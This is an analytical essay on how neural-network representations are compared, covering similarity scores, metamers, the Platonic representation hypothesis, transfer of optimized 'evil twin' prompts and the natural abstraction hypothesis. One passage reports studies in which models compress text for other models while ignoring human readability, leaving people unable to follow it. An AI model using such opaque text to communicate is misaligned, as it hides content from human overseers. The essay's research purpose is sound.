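Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It measures the distance d between the representations of every pair of inputs, then correlates one system's distances with the other's:

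$$\text{RSA} = \operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\big(d_A(i,j),\; d_B(i,j)\big)$$

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts each network's average representation and then takes the dot product K(i, j) of every pair of representations. The score runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_A(i,j)\,K_B(i,j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_A(i,j)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_B(i,j)^2}}$$

The mutual nearest-neighbor score ignores the size of the distances. For each of n inputs, it lists the k closest other inputs in each network, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and averages the overlap:

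$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Three made-up networks represent each of six pictures by a single number. The last three columns compare networks 2 and 3 with network 1, using k = 1 for the neighbor score.

| Network | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck | Apple | Pear | RSA | CKA | Neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 30 | 31 | – | – | – |
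| 2 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 31 | 10 | 11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 30 | 31 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

Network 2 swaps the positions of the vehicles and the fruit, which sharply lowers the first two scores. But the cat is still closest to the dog, the car to the truck and the apple to the pear, so the neighbor score is perfect. Network 3 keeps the overall layout but puts the dog and the car closest to each other, so only four of the six neighbors match. Either network could be called the better match, depending on which score is reported.

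Rotating one network's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, changes none of the three scores. The neighbor score also stays the same under any stretching that keeps each input's neighbors in the same order of distance. None of the scores measures how the rest of the network uses the activations. Qian and colleagues make this point about RSA and CKA, whose scores can be high even if two systems rely on different features to tell cats from dogs.

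### Metamers are inputs at distance zero

If an input and its metamer have exactly the same representation, the distance between their representations is zero. Multiplying a network's activations by an invertible matrix M keeps that distance at zero and makes no other distance zero, so the metamers stay the same. But M can change every nonzero distance, and similarity scores compare those distances.

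For example, suppose a network stores 100 uncorrelated numbers that vary equally across the photographs. A second network is identical except that it multiplies one of the numbers by 10, and its next stage divides that number by 10 again. With sᵢ for the factor applied to each number and d = 100, the score is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{\sqrt{d\,\sum_i s_i^4}} = \frac{199}{\sqrt{100 \times 10{,}099}} \approx 0.20$$

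The networks give the same answer to every input, share every metamer, and are fooled by exactly the same adversarial perturbations, but their CKA is only 0.20. (A real metamer search stops at a close match, and the rescaling changes which matches count as close, so in practice the two sets of metamers would differ a little.)

Training can produce such differences too. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained simple networks, which compute only weighted sums, to reproduce their input. Under plain gradient descent, the starting weights determine how each network stretches its hidden activations. Even with unlimited data, when all runs should learn the same function, none of 500 pairs came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA score. A penalty on large weights removed this dependence, and pairs trained on 4,096 or more examples then agreed reliably.

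The opposite failure occurs in the two-number world from the first section, where network A stores x₁ and network B stores x₂. The two numbers are equal in every natural input, so all three scores are perfect. But the only metamer of (1, 1) that A and B share is (1, 1) itself.

A perfect CKA would guarantee shared metamers if the scored inputs included the metamers. Distances between inputs in one network would then be proportional to those in the other, so two inputs with the same representation in one would also have the same representation in the other. A perfect score on photographs alone gives no such guarantee. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) explain that invariance is a causal property. It concerns what happens when someone changes an input, which can't be determined by passively observing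 activations on a fixed set of inputs. They add that sharing invariances can be one-sided. For example, a network that gives every input the same representation has all the invariances of every other network, but other networks don't have all of its invariances. A symmetric score can't show this difference because it has the same value in both directions.

Some other scores, such as those based on canonical correlation analysis, are unaffected by any invertible linear map of the activations, as metamers are. They would give the rescaled network a perfect score, but they can also give unrelated networks one. If each network has 4,096 activations per input and the comparison uses 1,024 inputs, a linear map can usually match the activations of any two networks perfectly.

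### Both measurements on the same networks

Nanda and colleagues turned CKA into a test of shared invariance. Starting from random pixels, they make metamers X′ of a set of photographs X for a reference network m₁. They then show both sets to a second network m₂ and score how similarly it represents them:

$$\text{STIR}(m_2 \mid m_1) = \text{CKA}\big(m_2(X),\; m_2(X')\big)$$

STIR stands for Similarity Through Inverted Representations. A score near 1 means that m₂ also represents each photograph and its metamer nearly alike. The table gives results for pairs of ResNet18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, compared at the last stage before the class scores. Where the table shows two figures, each comes from making the metamers with a different network in the pair.

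| Pair of networks | CKA on photographs | STIR | Same answer to the metamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both standard | 0.967 | 0.605, 0.562 | 52%, 35% |
| Both adversarially trained | 0.937 | 0.934, 0.939 | 89%, 90% |
| Metamers from the standard network, shown to the adversarially trained one | 0.536 | 0.405 | 14% |
| Metamers from the adversarially trained network, shown to the standard one | 0.536 | 0.509 | 56% |

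The two standard networks score slightly higher than the two adversarially trained ones on CKA but much lower on shared invariance. Despite a CKA of 0.967, the standard networks disagreed on roughly half or more of each other's metamers. Nanda and colleagues also found it much easier to make controversial stimuli for the standard pair.

CKA correctly gave its lowest score to the mixed pair, which shared the fewest invariances. But CKA's score is the same in both directions, while these two networks' agreement on metamers ranged from 14% to 56% depending on which network made the images.

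The low figures for standard networks come mainly from their later stages. The early stages of separately trained networks shared most of their invariances, which fits the earlier finding that people and other networks recognize early-stage metamers best. With adversarial training, sharing stayed high at every stage, even between networks trained on two different datasets. However, sharing also depended on the training method. Three methods for resisting perturbations produced about equally robust networks, yet most comparisons between methods gave a STIR of only around 0.5.

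Nanda and colleagues also ran a harsher search, for images that m₁ treats as equal to the photograph but m₂ treats as very different. With this search, the score fell below 0.1 for every pair, including the two adversarially trained networks. So even the networks that had seemed almost interchangeable had many unshared invariances, which a search from random pixels seldom found.

*What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*, a 2023 paper, uses STIR to compare a network before and after further training. STIR's score depends on which version is the reference, so it can separate the invariances the network loses from those it gains, whereas CKA shows only that the representation has changed.

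The attacks on internal activations that Gupta and colleagues reported could have failed because the models use different coordinates, a difference CKA ignores by design. Different coordinates can't explain the failures in the table above, because Nanda and colleagues showed each network ordinary pixels.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known claim based on similarity scores comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that networks trained with different data, objectives and types of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, images and sentences correspond to the shadows, and networks learn to represent the reality that produces them.

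"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models with each other by mutual nearest neighbors on photographs of places. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were more similar to each other than models that did badly were. The paper also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, the score is how many of the 10 nearest pictures in the vision model have captions among the 10 nearest to its own caption in the language model. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher with vision models.

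Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to favor simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world, in which a model learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Its best solution, up to a constant c, satisfies

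$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

The fraction measures how much more often two observations occur together than chance would predict. If leashes appear with dogs eight times as often as they would by chance, the dot product is log 8 plus the constant, whether the model learned from photographs or sentences. All such models therefore learn the same dot products.

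The argument requires every event to have exactly one image and one description, with no information lost in either. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that this assumption already makes the statistics of every modality identical. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the limit, and ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech." They expect convergence only up to the information shared by two kinds of input, and found that more detailed captions raised the similarity scores.

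*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a theorem for a different kind of training. If two modalities depict the same world, and the training pairs in both connect the same states of that world, the learned representations are the same up to a rotation. Next-word prediction does not fit these conditions well, which may be why language models align with vision only partly. The paper's 109-million-parameter text encoder aligned better than language models 660 times its size. If the rotation held for all possible inputs, one model's metamers would also be metamers for the other. But the theorem's conditions concern inputs that depict the shared world, which noise-like metamers do not.

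The highest vision–language score in 2024 was 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that was strong or weak agreement. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared every stage of one vision model, DINOv3, with every stage of one language model, Qwen3-8B, on the Wikipedia pictures. The highest score was 0.143, so even the best-matched stages shared on average only between one and two of ten neighbors. For comparison, two vision models shared about five. The vision–language score rose above 0.3 with the longer, cleaner captions of another dataset, which was higher than the score for CLIP, a model trained to match images to text.

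Language models that did better on a broad knowledge test still agreed more with vision models. The similarity score correlated with accuracy on that test at 0.66 for the detailed captions and 0.46 for the short Wikipedia captions. It did not correlate significantly with scores on grade-school mathematics problems. The trend therefore seems to hold for knowledge about the visible world rather than for ability in general.

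### Chance similarity in large models

Even unrelated representations have similarity scores above zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the score expected by chance grows with model size, which could make larger models appear to converge when they don't.

One cause is width, the number of activations at a stage. With many activations and few inputs, some dot products will line up by accident. Shi and colleagues give the average CKA after randomly re-pairing the inputs as

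$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{D_A D_B}}{n-1}$$

where D is a network's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its activations vary much. With n = 1,024 and an effective dimension of 100 in both networks, chance gives a CKA of about 0.1. The neighbor score's chance level is k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 for k = 10 however wide the networks are.

The other cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every stage of one network with every stage of the other and report the highest score, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck. Two 24-stage networks give 576 comparisons, while two 12-stage networks give 144.

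Gröger and colleagues correct for both by permutation. They shuffle which caption goes with which picture, apply the same shuffle at every stage of one network, and recompute the highest score. Many shuffles show what scores arise with no real relationship. The threshold τ is the level that only about 5% of them exceed, and the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

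A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125, while a perfect score stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Linear CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the neighbor score's correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbors but not on the overall layout, and call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

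Shi and colleagues accept the neighbor result but dispute the conclusion about layout. The stage with the largest chance level sets the threshold for the highest score, even if a different stage gave that score. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this calibration turned a rising trend in CKA with model size (a rank correlation of 0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). In the Pythia family, the trend barely changed. When they calibrated the score at a fixed stage instead, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. LLaMA-1 had only three model sizes, so its figures are weak evidence on their own, but they show how much the trend can depend on the calibration procedure.

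The trends in similarity scores also depend on how the data are prepared. Huh and colleagues trimmed unusually large activations before computing their scores. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the middle stage of the same BLOOMZ models, the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in the neighbor score from 0.84 to −0.92. Whether the overall layout converges is unsettled. The neighbor trend holds up well after calibration, but reports of it still need to state how the data were prepared.

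### Neighbors, distances and fine detail

The neighbor score depends only on which inputs are close to each other, while CKA covers the whole layout and depends on how large the distances are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences. To compare whole layouts, it connects all the inputs in each model using the set of links with the smallest total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two models share. It then adds distance to both comparisons by giving a shared neighbor or link less credit when the models disagree about how far apart the two inputs are.

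The shared links increased with model ability much as the shared neighbors did. Requiring lengths to agree as well lowered both scores at nearly the same rate. With a mild penalty for disagreement, the neighbor score fell to 86% of its original value and the tree score to 83%. With a strict penalty, each fell to less than 6%, and the upward trend with model ability flattened. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both near and far, but much less on the distances between them.

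The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the claim about the whole layout. Every input's link to its nearest neighbor belongs to the tree, so the tree score partly repeats the neighbor score. The trees for networks 1 and 2 in the first table have five links each and share three, which are the nearest-neighbor pairs. The tree score is therefore 0.6 even though the vehicles and fruit have changed places. In the real models Shi and colleagues examined, nearest-neighbor links made up about 88% of the shared links.

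*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, a September 2026 paper, compares models by the direction from one input's representation to another's. It reports that models share these directions even where the inputs' positions don't match after alignment. It also finds that part of each model's representation, tied to that model's particular abilities, does not align with other models' representations under a linear map.

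Agreement on nearest neighbors can fall as the collection of inputs grows. With only 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicle, and any two reasonably good models will pick it. With millions, the vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, and the score for ten neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement held steady only if the number of neighbors grew with the collection, so that they were always the closest 1%. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

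Shi and colleagues reply that the fall comes at least partly from the change of scale, since the ten nearest items in a larger collection are much closer. This explanation hardly weakens the conclusion of Koepke and colleagues, who claim that models agree less at close range. The fall also doesn't happen for all models. When Shi and colleagues increased a collection from 256 to 16,384 images, the typical vision–language score fell by about a factor of ten, while scores for pairs of language models that differed only in random seed hardly changed.

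This matters for optimized inputs because many of them depend on fine distinctions. A perturbation that changes a model's classification of a photograph from one dog breed to another needs only a small shift within a category, where vision and language models agree least. Knowing that two models both place dogs near other dogs is therefore little help in predicting how a perturbation made for one would affect the other.

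### Agreement with people and brains

Almost all of this evidence compares models with each other. Huh and colleagues also cite studies in which networks resemble brains, and suggest that both face the same problem of extracting structure from the world. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the agreement between vision and language models follows fine distinctions in human judgments.

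Networks that perform better can match brains less closely when the comparison uses the features that matter for a task. In the macaque comparison by Qian and colleagues, the more accurate a network was on ImageNet, the less its leanings between categories matched the monkeys', with a correlation of −0.70 across 43 networks. Training on larger datasets did not close the gap. The study used image-classification networks and recordings from two monkeys, so it doesn't refute convergence in general. But it counts against the idea that better performance automatically brings a network closer to a brain. It also shows that a score for overall layout can't replace a comparison of the features that two systems use.

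### What the activations stand for

Even perfect agreement among models would not settle what their activations represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise this problem using an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. We would like to say that the state represents a dog and that the horse caused an error. But if a state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "dog or horse in poor light", and there was no error. Two systems could share both the state and the response to the horse, and their similarity score would be equally high under either interpretation.

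Landau and Keren favor accounts on which a state's content depends on how the rest of the system uses it and on which uses led to success, through evolution or learning. They conclude that similarity scores support the modest claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, but not the stronger claim that the models are recovering the structure of reality.

The objection is fair against the stronger claim, but it doesn't affect the statistical version of the hypothesis. Their appeal to Gröger and colleagues is less convincing. They treat the calibration result as a practical case of Fodor's problem, but whether two sets of activations are similar by chance is a separate question from what either set represents.

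Optimized inputs are a concrete example of Fodor's problem. A late-stage metamer of a dog puts a standard network in the same state as a photograph of a dog, though people see only noise. So images that no person would group with dogs can also cause that state. Whether the network has misclassified the metamer or correctly applied its own category depends on the theory of content, and cannot be determined from similarity scores.

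### What a high score supports

A high score is good evidence that two networks organize inputs of the kind scored in similar ways, provided the score is well above chance and the researcher fixed the preparation in advance. If CKA is high, a linear map between the two networks will probably work on further inputs of the same kind. Huh and colleagues cite experiments in which a single linear map connected a vision model to a language model well enough for the combined system to caption images. A high neighbor score supports only the weaker conclusion that the networks will group similar things together, at the level of detail set by k and the size of the collection.

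Even if two networks have a high similarity score on natural inputs, an input optimized against one may not work on the other, because optimization can produce inputs unlike those used to compute the score. Transfer is also possible when the score is low, as the rescaled network shows.

Researchers could narrow the gap by including optimized inputs in the scored set, as Nanda and colleagues did with CKA. They could run a similar test with the neighbor score by making a metamer of a photograph with one vision model, then finding the photographs closest to it in another. If these were also the original photograph's nearest neighbors, the two models' shared neighborhoods would extend beyond natural images.

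## Whether optimized prompts carry over to other language models and to readers

Most of the transfer tests so far used images, where a search can brighten a pixel slightly. Text needs a different kind of search because a language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The search can only swap one token for another, with no intermediate steps between "cat" and "truck".

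### How a search changes text

A model's first step turns each token into a vector, so the gradient still shows which way that vector should move to lower the loss L. But moving it usually leads to a vector that belongs to no token. The search therefore uses the gradient only to estimate the effect of replacing token u with token v:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_v - e_u)\cdot\nabla_{e_u} L$$

Here e is a token's vector. The estimate is rough because a swap changes e by more than a small step, so the program runs the model on a sample of the most promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats the process. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ prompts of ten tokens, so a failed search is weak evidence that no good prompt exists.

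The alternative is to optimize the prompt's vectors without requiring them to match real tokens. The resulting continuous prompts can't be typed as text. Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) found in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* that these prompts mostly fail on other models, whose vectors use different coordinates.

### Transfer to other models

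Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for gibberish that could replace a plain instruction. They collected 100 responses d₁, …, d₁₀₀ that a model gave to the instruction, then searched for the prompt p that made those responses most probable:

$$\max_p \sum_{i=1}^{100} \log P(d_i \mid p)$$

For "Describe the star formation process", the search produced "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect". They call such a prompt an evil twin.

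For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4 guess the instruction from the responses, and it produced "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which means nearly the same thing to a person as the original. Yet the responses were typically about 80 times less probable under the evil twin than under the original instruction, and about 12 million times less probable under GPT-4's guess. These ratios are large partly because the responses are long, so small differences at each token multiply. A prompt can evidently score well on this measure by matching the exact wording of the responses, without stating the request better.

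Rakotonirina and colleagues aimed instead to retrieve facts. For each of 41 relations, their search chose five tokens to link a subject to a missing word, such as a company to the city where it is headquartered. The search favored tokens that made the right answer probable across the relation's training facts, which averaged about 600 per relation.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for garbled strings from which two models could reconstruct a plain sentence. They then gave the strings to other models, along with questions in plain English. The table shows averages for models that took no part in each search, except in the first row, which shows the range.

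| Task | Models used in the search | Other models tested | Success with optimized prompts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow an instruction | Vicuna-7B | 13 | 36–75% | 71% on Vicuna-7B itself |
| Complete a fact | BERT-base | 14 | 25.2% | Hand-written prompts 21.1%, most common answer 26.9% |
| Complete a fact | BERT-base and T5-large | 13 | 27.4% | Hand-written prompts 20.5%, most common answer 26.9% |
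| Answer a question about an invented fact | Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B | 5 | 80% | Plain text 98%, shuffled words 54% |
| Solve a simple math problem | Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B | 5 | 54% | Plain text 88%, shuffled words 27% |

The impressive results in the first row lack the comparison we need most. GPT-4 judged whether each response answered the original instruction, and only the top rating counted as success. The evil twins in this test started out as GPT-4's readable guesses at the instruction, and Melamed and colleagues don't report how well the unaltered guesses would have done on the same models. The starting point clearly matters, since searches that began with a guess ended up closer to the original instruction than the guess itself in 92% of cases, compared with only 54% for searches that began with arbitrary tokens.

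In the fact-retrieval experiment, always giving the most common answer for each relation would have beaten the prompts optimized on BERT-base. Hand-written English prompts did even worse, so part of the problem is that these small, old models are hard to prompt by any method. Using both BERT-base and T5-large in the search helped by about 3 percentage points. Another pairing did worse than one of its two models alone, so adding models to the search is less dependable here than for images.

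Melamed and colleagues also report that evil twins transfer well from larger models to smaller ones but worse in the other direction. I think this is mostly an artifact of their measure, which divides the mismatch on the new model by the mismatch on the old one. Larger models have larger mismatches even with their own prompts, which raises the ratio when the new model is the larger one. Compared instead with prompts optimized on the receiving model, transferred prompts had a 35% larger mismatch going from the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to the 70-million-parameter one, and a 44% larger mismatch going the other way. These models were also trained on the same data in the same order, so their agreement is weak evidence of convergence.

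### Whether keywords do the work

A simpler explanation is that the strings contain a few meaningful words and the models ignore the rest. Duan and colleagues' shuffled-word baseline, which is also where their search starts, tests this fairly directly. It consists of the plain sentence's words in random order with some exclamation marks added. The five models could answer about half of the questions on invented facts from the shuffled words alone. The search closed 59% of the gap between the shuffled words and plain text on those questions, and 44% on the math problems.

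Keywords explain a lot of the result but not all of it. They do seem necessary, because performance was much worse when Duan and colleagues kept the original words out of both the starting string and the candidate swaps.

Melamed and colleagues tested the same idea on evil twins and got what looks like the opposite result. Replacing one token at a time with a placeholder for an unknown token generally changed the model's output more for evil twins than for plain instructions, even though many tokens in the evil twins look like junk.

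*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) helps reconcile the two findings. The researchers studied 208 prompts of ten tokens, each optimized to make Pythia-6.9B produce one particular continuation. About a fifth of the tokens could be deleted without changing the continuation. The researchers then replaced each remaining token with 10,000 common tokens, one at a time. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, and these were often related words, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Other tokens had hundreds of unrelated substitutes, but deleting the original token changed the continuation. A token can therefore be necessary without having a particular meaning, so the placeholder test doesn't refute the keyword explanation.

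The last token was almost always necessary, and it usually led naturally into the continuation. A reader can see the connection in one prompt that contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ended in "they", which the model continued with "attack the body's own tissues."

However, the order of the keywords also matters. Shuffling all but the last token of the optimized prompts almost completely changed the continuation, with an average overlap of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffling ordinary prose in the same way had a similar effect, with an overlap of 0.03. The model also produced the same continuation after an average of 61% of the tokens were removed from ordinary prose. Even in ordinary prose, therefore, the continuation depends on some words and not others, and the search exploits this.

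The foreign fragments and odd symbols in optimized prompts matter less than they appear to. When Melamed and colleagues restricted one search to tokens found in English text, the resulting prompts matched the original instructions about as well as those from the unrestricted search.

Models process these strings differently from prose. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) describes a distinct pathway for them, and *Talking Nonsense* (2024) reports that gibberish prompts form their own clusters in models' representations. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) could tell optimized prompts from natural ones using a small subset of activations. An evil twin is therefore like a metamer only at the model's output, since it produces much the same response as the original prompt through different internal processing. Its transfer to other models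 is better evidence that they behave alike than that they represent the two prompts alike. But the 2025 paper gives some evidence of internal similarity between models, since optimized prompts followed a similar path through several model families.

### What readers make of the prompts

A prompt that works on several models but means nothing to readers is evidence that the models agree with each other but not with people. The images that ten networks labelled alike and people labelled differently were the same kind of evidence. For text, the claim that such prompts work on several models has decent support, but the claim that they mean nothing to readers rests mostly on researchers' impressions. Nobody asked readers what the prompts meant in any of the three transfer experiments.

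I suspect readers would understand more of these prompts than the word "gibberish" suggests. The evil twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" is "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". One of Duan and colleagues' strings, which stands for a sentence about a company's share price, still contains "stock", "price", "last" and "20%". A reader who was shown that string and asked how much the price rose would probably answer correctly.

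*Evil twins are not that evil* reports the closest thing to a reader test in this line of work, a small one in which its four authors marked the tokens that seemed important. The tokens they picked tended to have far fewer substitutes. But they could see the continuation while they judged, which made the task much easier than working out what a prompt will do.

Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, tested human readers, but on text that models wrote rather than text found by an optimization search. They told models to compress passages for another model and to ignore human readability. University students and Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered multiple-choice questions about ten passages. The students did worse with the compressed versions than with the originals, while Gemini's accuracy stayed high.

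This is the pattern we were looking for, but the mix of languages could also explain it. The instructions encouraged the models to mix Chinese, German, Japanese and Latin with emoji and logical symbols. A student who can't read Chinese will miss a Chinese word even if the student and the model share the concept. A fairer test would use readers who know the languages, or restrict the text to one language.

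The agreement among current models is more convincing. When five other models read text compressed by GPT-5.4, they answered 89% to 94% of questions correctly, compared with 93% to 97% from the original passages. With text compressed by Kimi, accuracy was lower, at 70% to 77%. But Kimi itself scored only 69% on its own text, so its compression probably lost information rather than encoding it in a way only Kimi could read.

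### When readable prompts fail

Private codes do seem to occur in models that match images to text. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a search put "hey darby pls violets" and similar nonsense in front of the class name "pug". The paper describes such prompts as codes specific to one model, and finds that prompts closer to fluent language transfer better. The fact-retrieval results fit this finding only loosely. The prompts that transferred best had a higher share of real English words than those from BERT-base alone (86% against 82%), but prompts from another pair of models had an even higher share and transferred no better than BERT-base's.

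Optimized prompts also transfer unevenly when they consist of ordinary instructions, which models can improve by rewriting them. The results from 2026 go in every direction:

- In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts optimized for one model helped another in 31 of 49 pairings and hurt in 16. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.
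- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tried system prompts across 11 models on a test of logical inference. On average, a prompt optimized for another model lowered accuracy by 1.4%.
- In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026), prompts for answering questions about images transferred from three models to a fourth. All three beat a prompt that an older method had optimized directly on the fourth model, by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points.

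A prompt's failure to transfer to a second model is poor evidence that the prompt is a meaningless code, because even sensible advice can fail to help a model that already follows it or has different weaknesses.

Optimized prompts can also fail on other models because they leave out too much. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts automatically and found that they usually still worked on other models, except when they became very short. This resembles the problem with metamers, where the search keeps only what its own model needs and the observer may need more.

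### Text for a single internal feature

Feature visualization optimizes an input to activate something inside the model, rather than to produce a particular output as all these searches do. It has developed more slowly for text than for images. An early attempt, *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), optimized a weighted blend of all 30,522 entries in BERT's vocabulary instead of swapping tokens. Such a blend can activate a neuron strongly without corresponding to any readable word.

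More recent work searches for actual text and usually targets entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary instead of single neurons. *ADAPT* (2026) uses dictionaries for Google's Gemma models and searches for the text that most activates a chosen entry. *ContextBench* (2025) scores methods on whether they activate the chosen feature while keeping the text fluent. Because the search favors fluent text, a readable result may reflect the search as much as the model.

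The swap test suggested for pictures of matched concepts would be useful here too. Readers could also say what they think the text is about, without seeing the feature's label. If the text activated the matching feature in a second model but readers couldn't tell what it was about, that would be much better evidence of a concept shared only by models than an evil twin about aerating soil.

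## Whether convergence supports the claim that AI systems will share human concepts

Much of the interest in convergence comes from claims about future AI systems. Developers should find it easier to instruct and inspect systems that form the same concepts as people. If systems form very different concepts, their good behavior in familiar situations may be a poor predictor of their behavior in new ones.

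### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that most human concepts are not unique to humans. In a slide presentation, Wentworth states it as "a wide range of cognitive architectures converge to approximately the same abstract concepts."

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that the exact position of each cell in a tree has no predictable effect on anything far away, because noise swamps it. On this view, a system with limited capacity that has to predict distant things will therefore keep only a short summary of the tree. What belongs in the summary depends on the world rather than on the system, so many systems should end up with the same one.

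Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) point out in *Natural Abstractions* that the hypothesis requires people and AI systems to use the same few summaries out of infinitely many possible ones. For example, a system could summarize a rotating gear by its speed and its temperature, or by any of infinitely many weighted sums of the two. They call the evidence from neural networks mixed. In one experiment on algebra problems, for instance, networks learned different representations even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order.

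### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, gave the idea a more exact form. They consider a system that observes two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and explains them by an unobserved quantity Λ, called a latent. The latent is natural if it meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

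Mediation means that, given Λ, one part holds no further information about the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ, since H is the remaining uncertainty about Λ.

| Candidate latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature of a gas, for two distant parts of it | Yes | Yes |
| The color of a bicycle, for small patches of its photograph | No, because the patches also share the lighting | Yes |
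| The complete state of the first part of the gas | Yes | No |

Suppose Alice's latent is natural, and Bob uses a different latent that satisfies mediation and makes the same predictions as Alice about X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent must then be a function of Bob's. X₁ or X₂ alone determines Alice's latent, so it contains only information they share, and all shared information passes through Bob's latent. They also prove that no other kind of latent has this guarantee, because Bob could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his latent, so each must determine Alice's.

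The guarantee weakens gradually when the conditions hold only approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side was more common in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for a single fair flip.

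These error bounds partly answer Chan, Lang and Jenner, who objected that earlier theorems held only in infinite limits. Two of their other objections still apply. One is that the result depends on how we divide the world into parts. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, we can infer the side from either particle's position. But physicists could equally describe the pair by its center and the distance between the particles, and knowing the distance doesn't help us infer the side. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on a division.

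The other objection is that a function translating one concept into another can exist but be impossible to compute in practice. Some scrambling functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled version of a concept contains all the information in the original, so the two would be equivalent under the theorem, even though nobody could recover the original from the scrambled version.

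### Inputs whose parts conflict

Even a perfect natural latent doesn't guarantee that two systems will agree on optimized inputs. In the two-number world from the first section, x₁ and x₂ are equal in every natural input, so their common value meets both conditions for a natural latent exactly. By the theorem, network A, which reads only x₁, and network B, which reads only x₂, have equivalent latents. Yet A's metamer of (1, 1) was (1, −0.7), which B classifies as negative. The theorem assumes that the systems make the same predictions about what they will observe, and neither predicts a pair like (1, −0.7).

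Redundancy allows this kind of hidden disagreement. Suppose a bicycle's color shows in 100 patches of a photograph. A network judges the color by the majority of five patches, and a person judges it by the majority of all 100. They agree on every ordinary photograph. But repainting three patches can change the network's answer, while it takes 51 to change the person's. A search against the network will find the five patches quickly, because the gradient is zero everywhere else.

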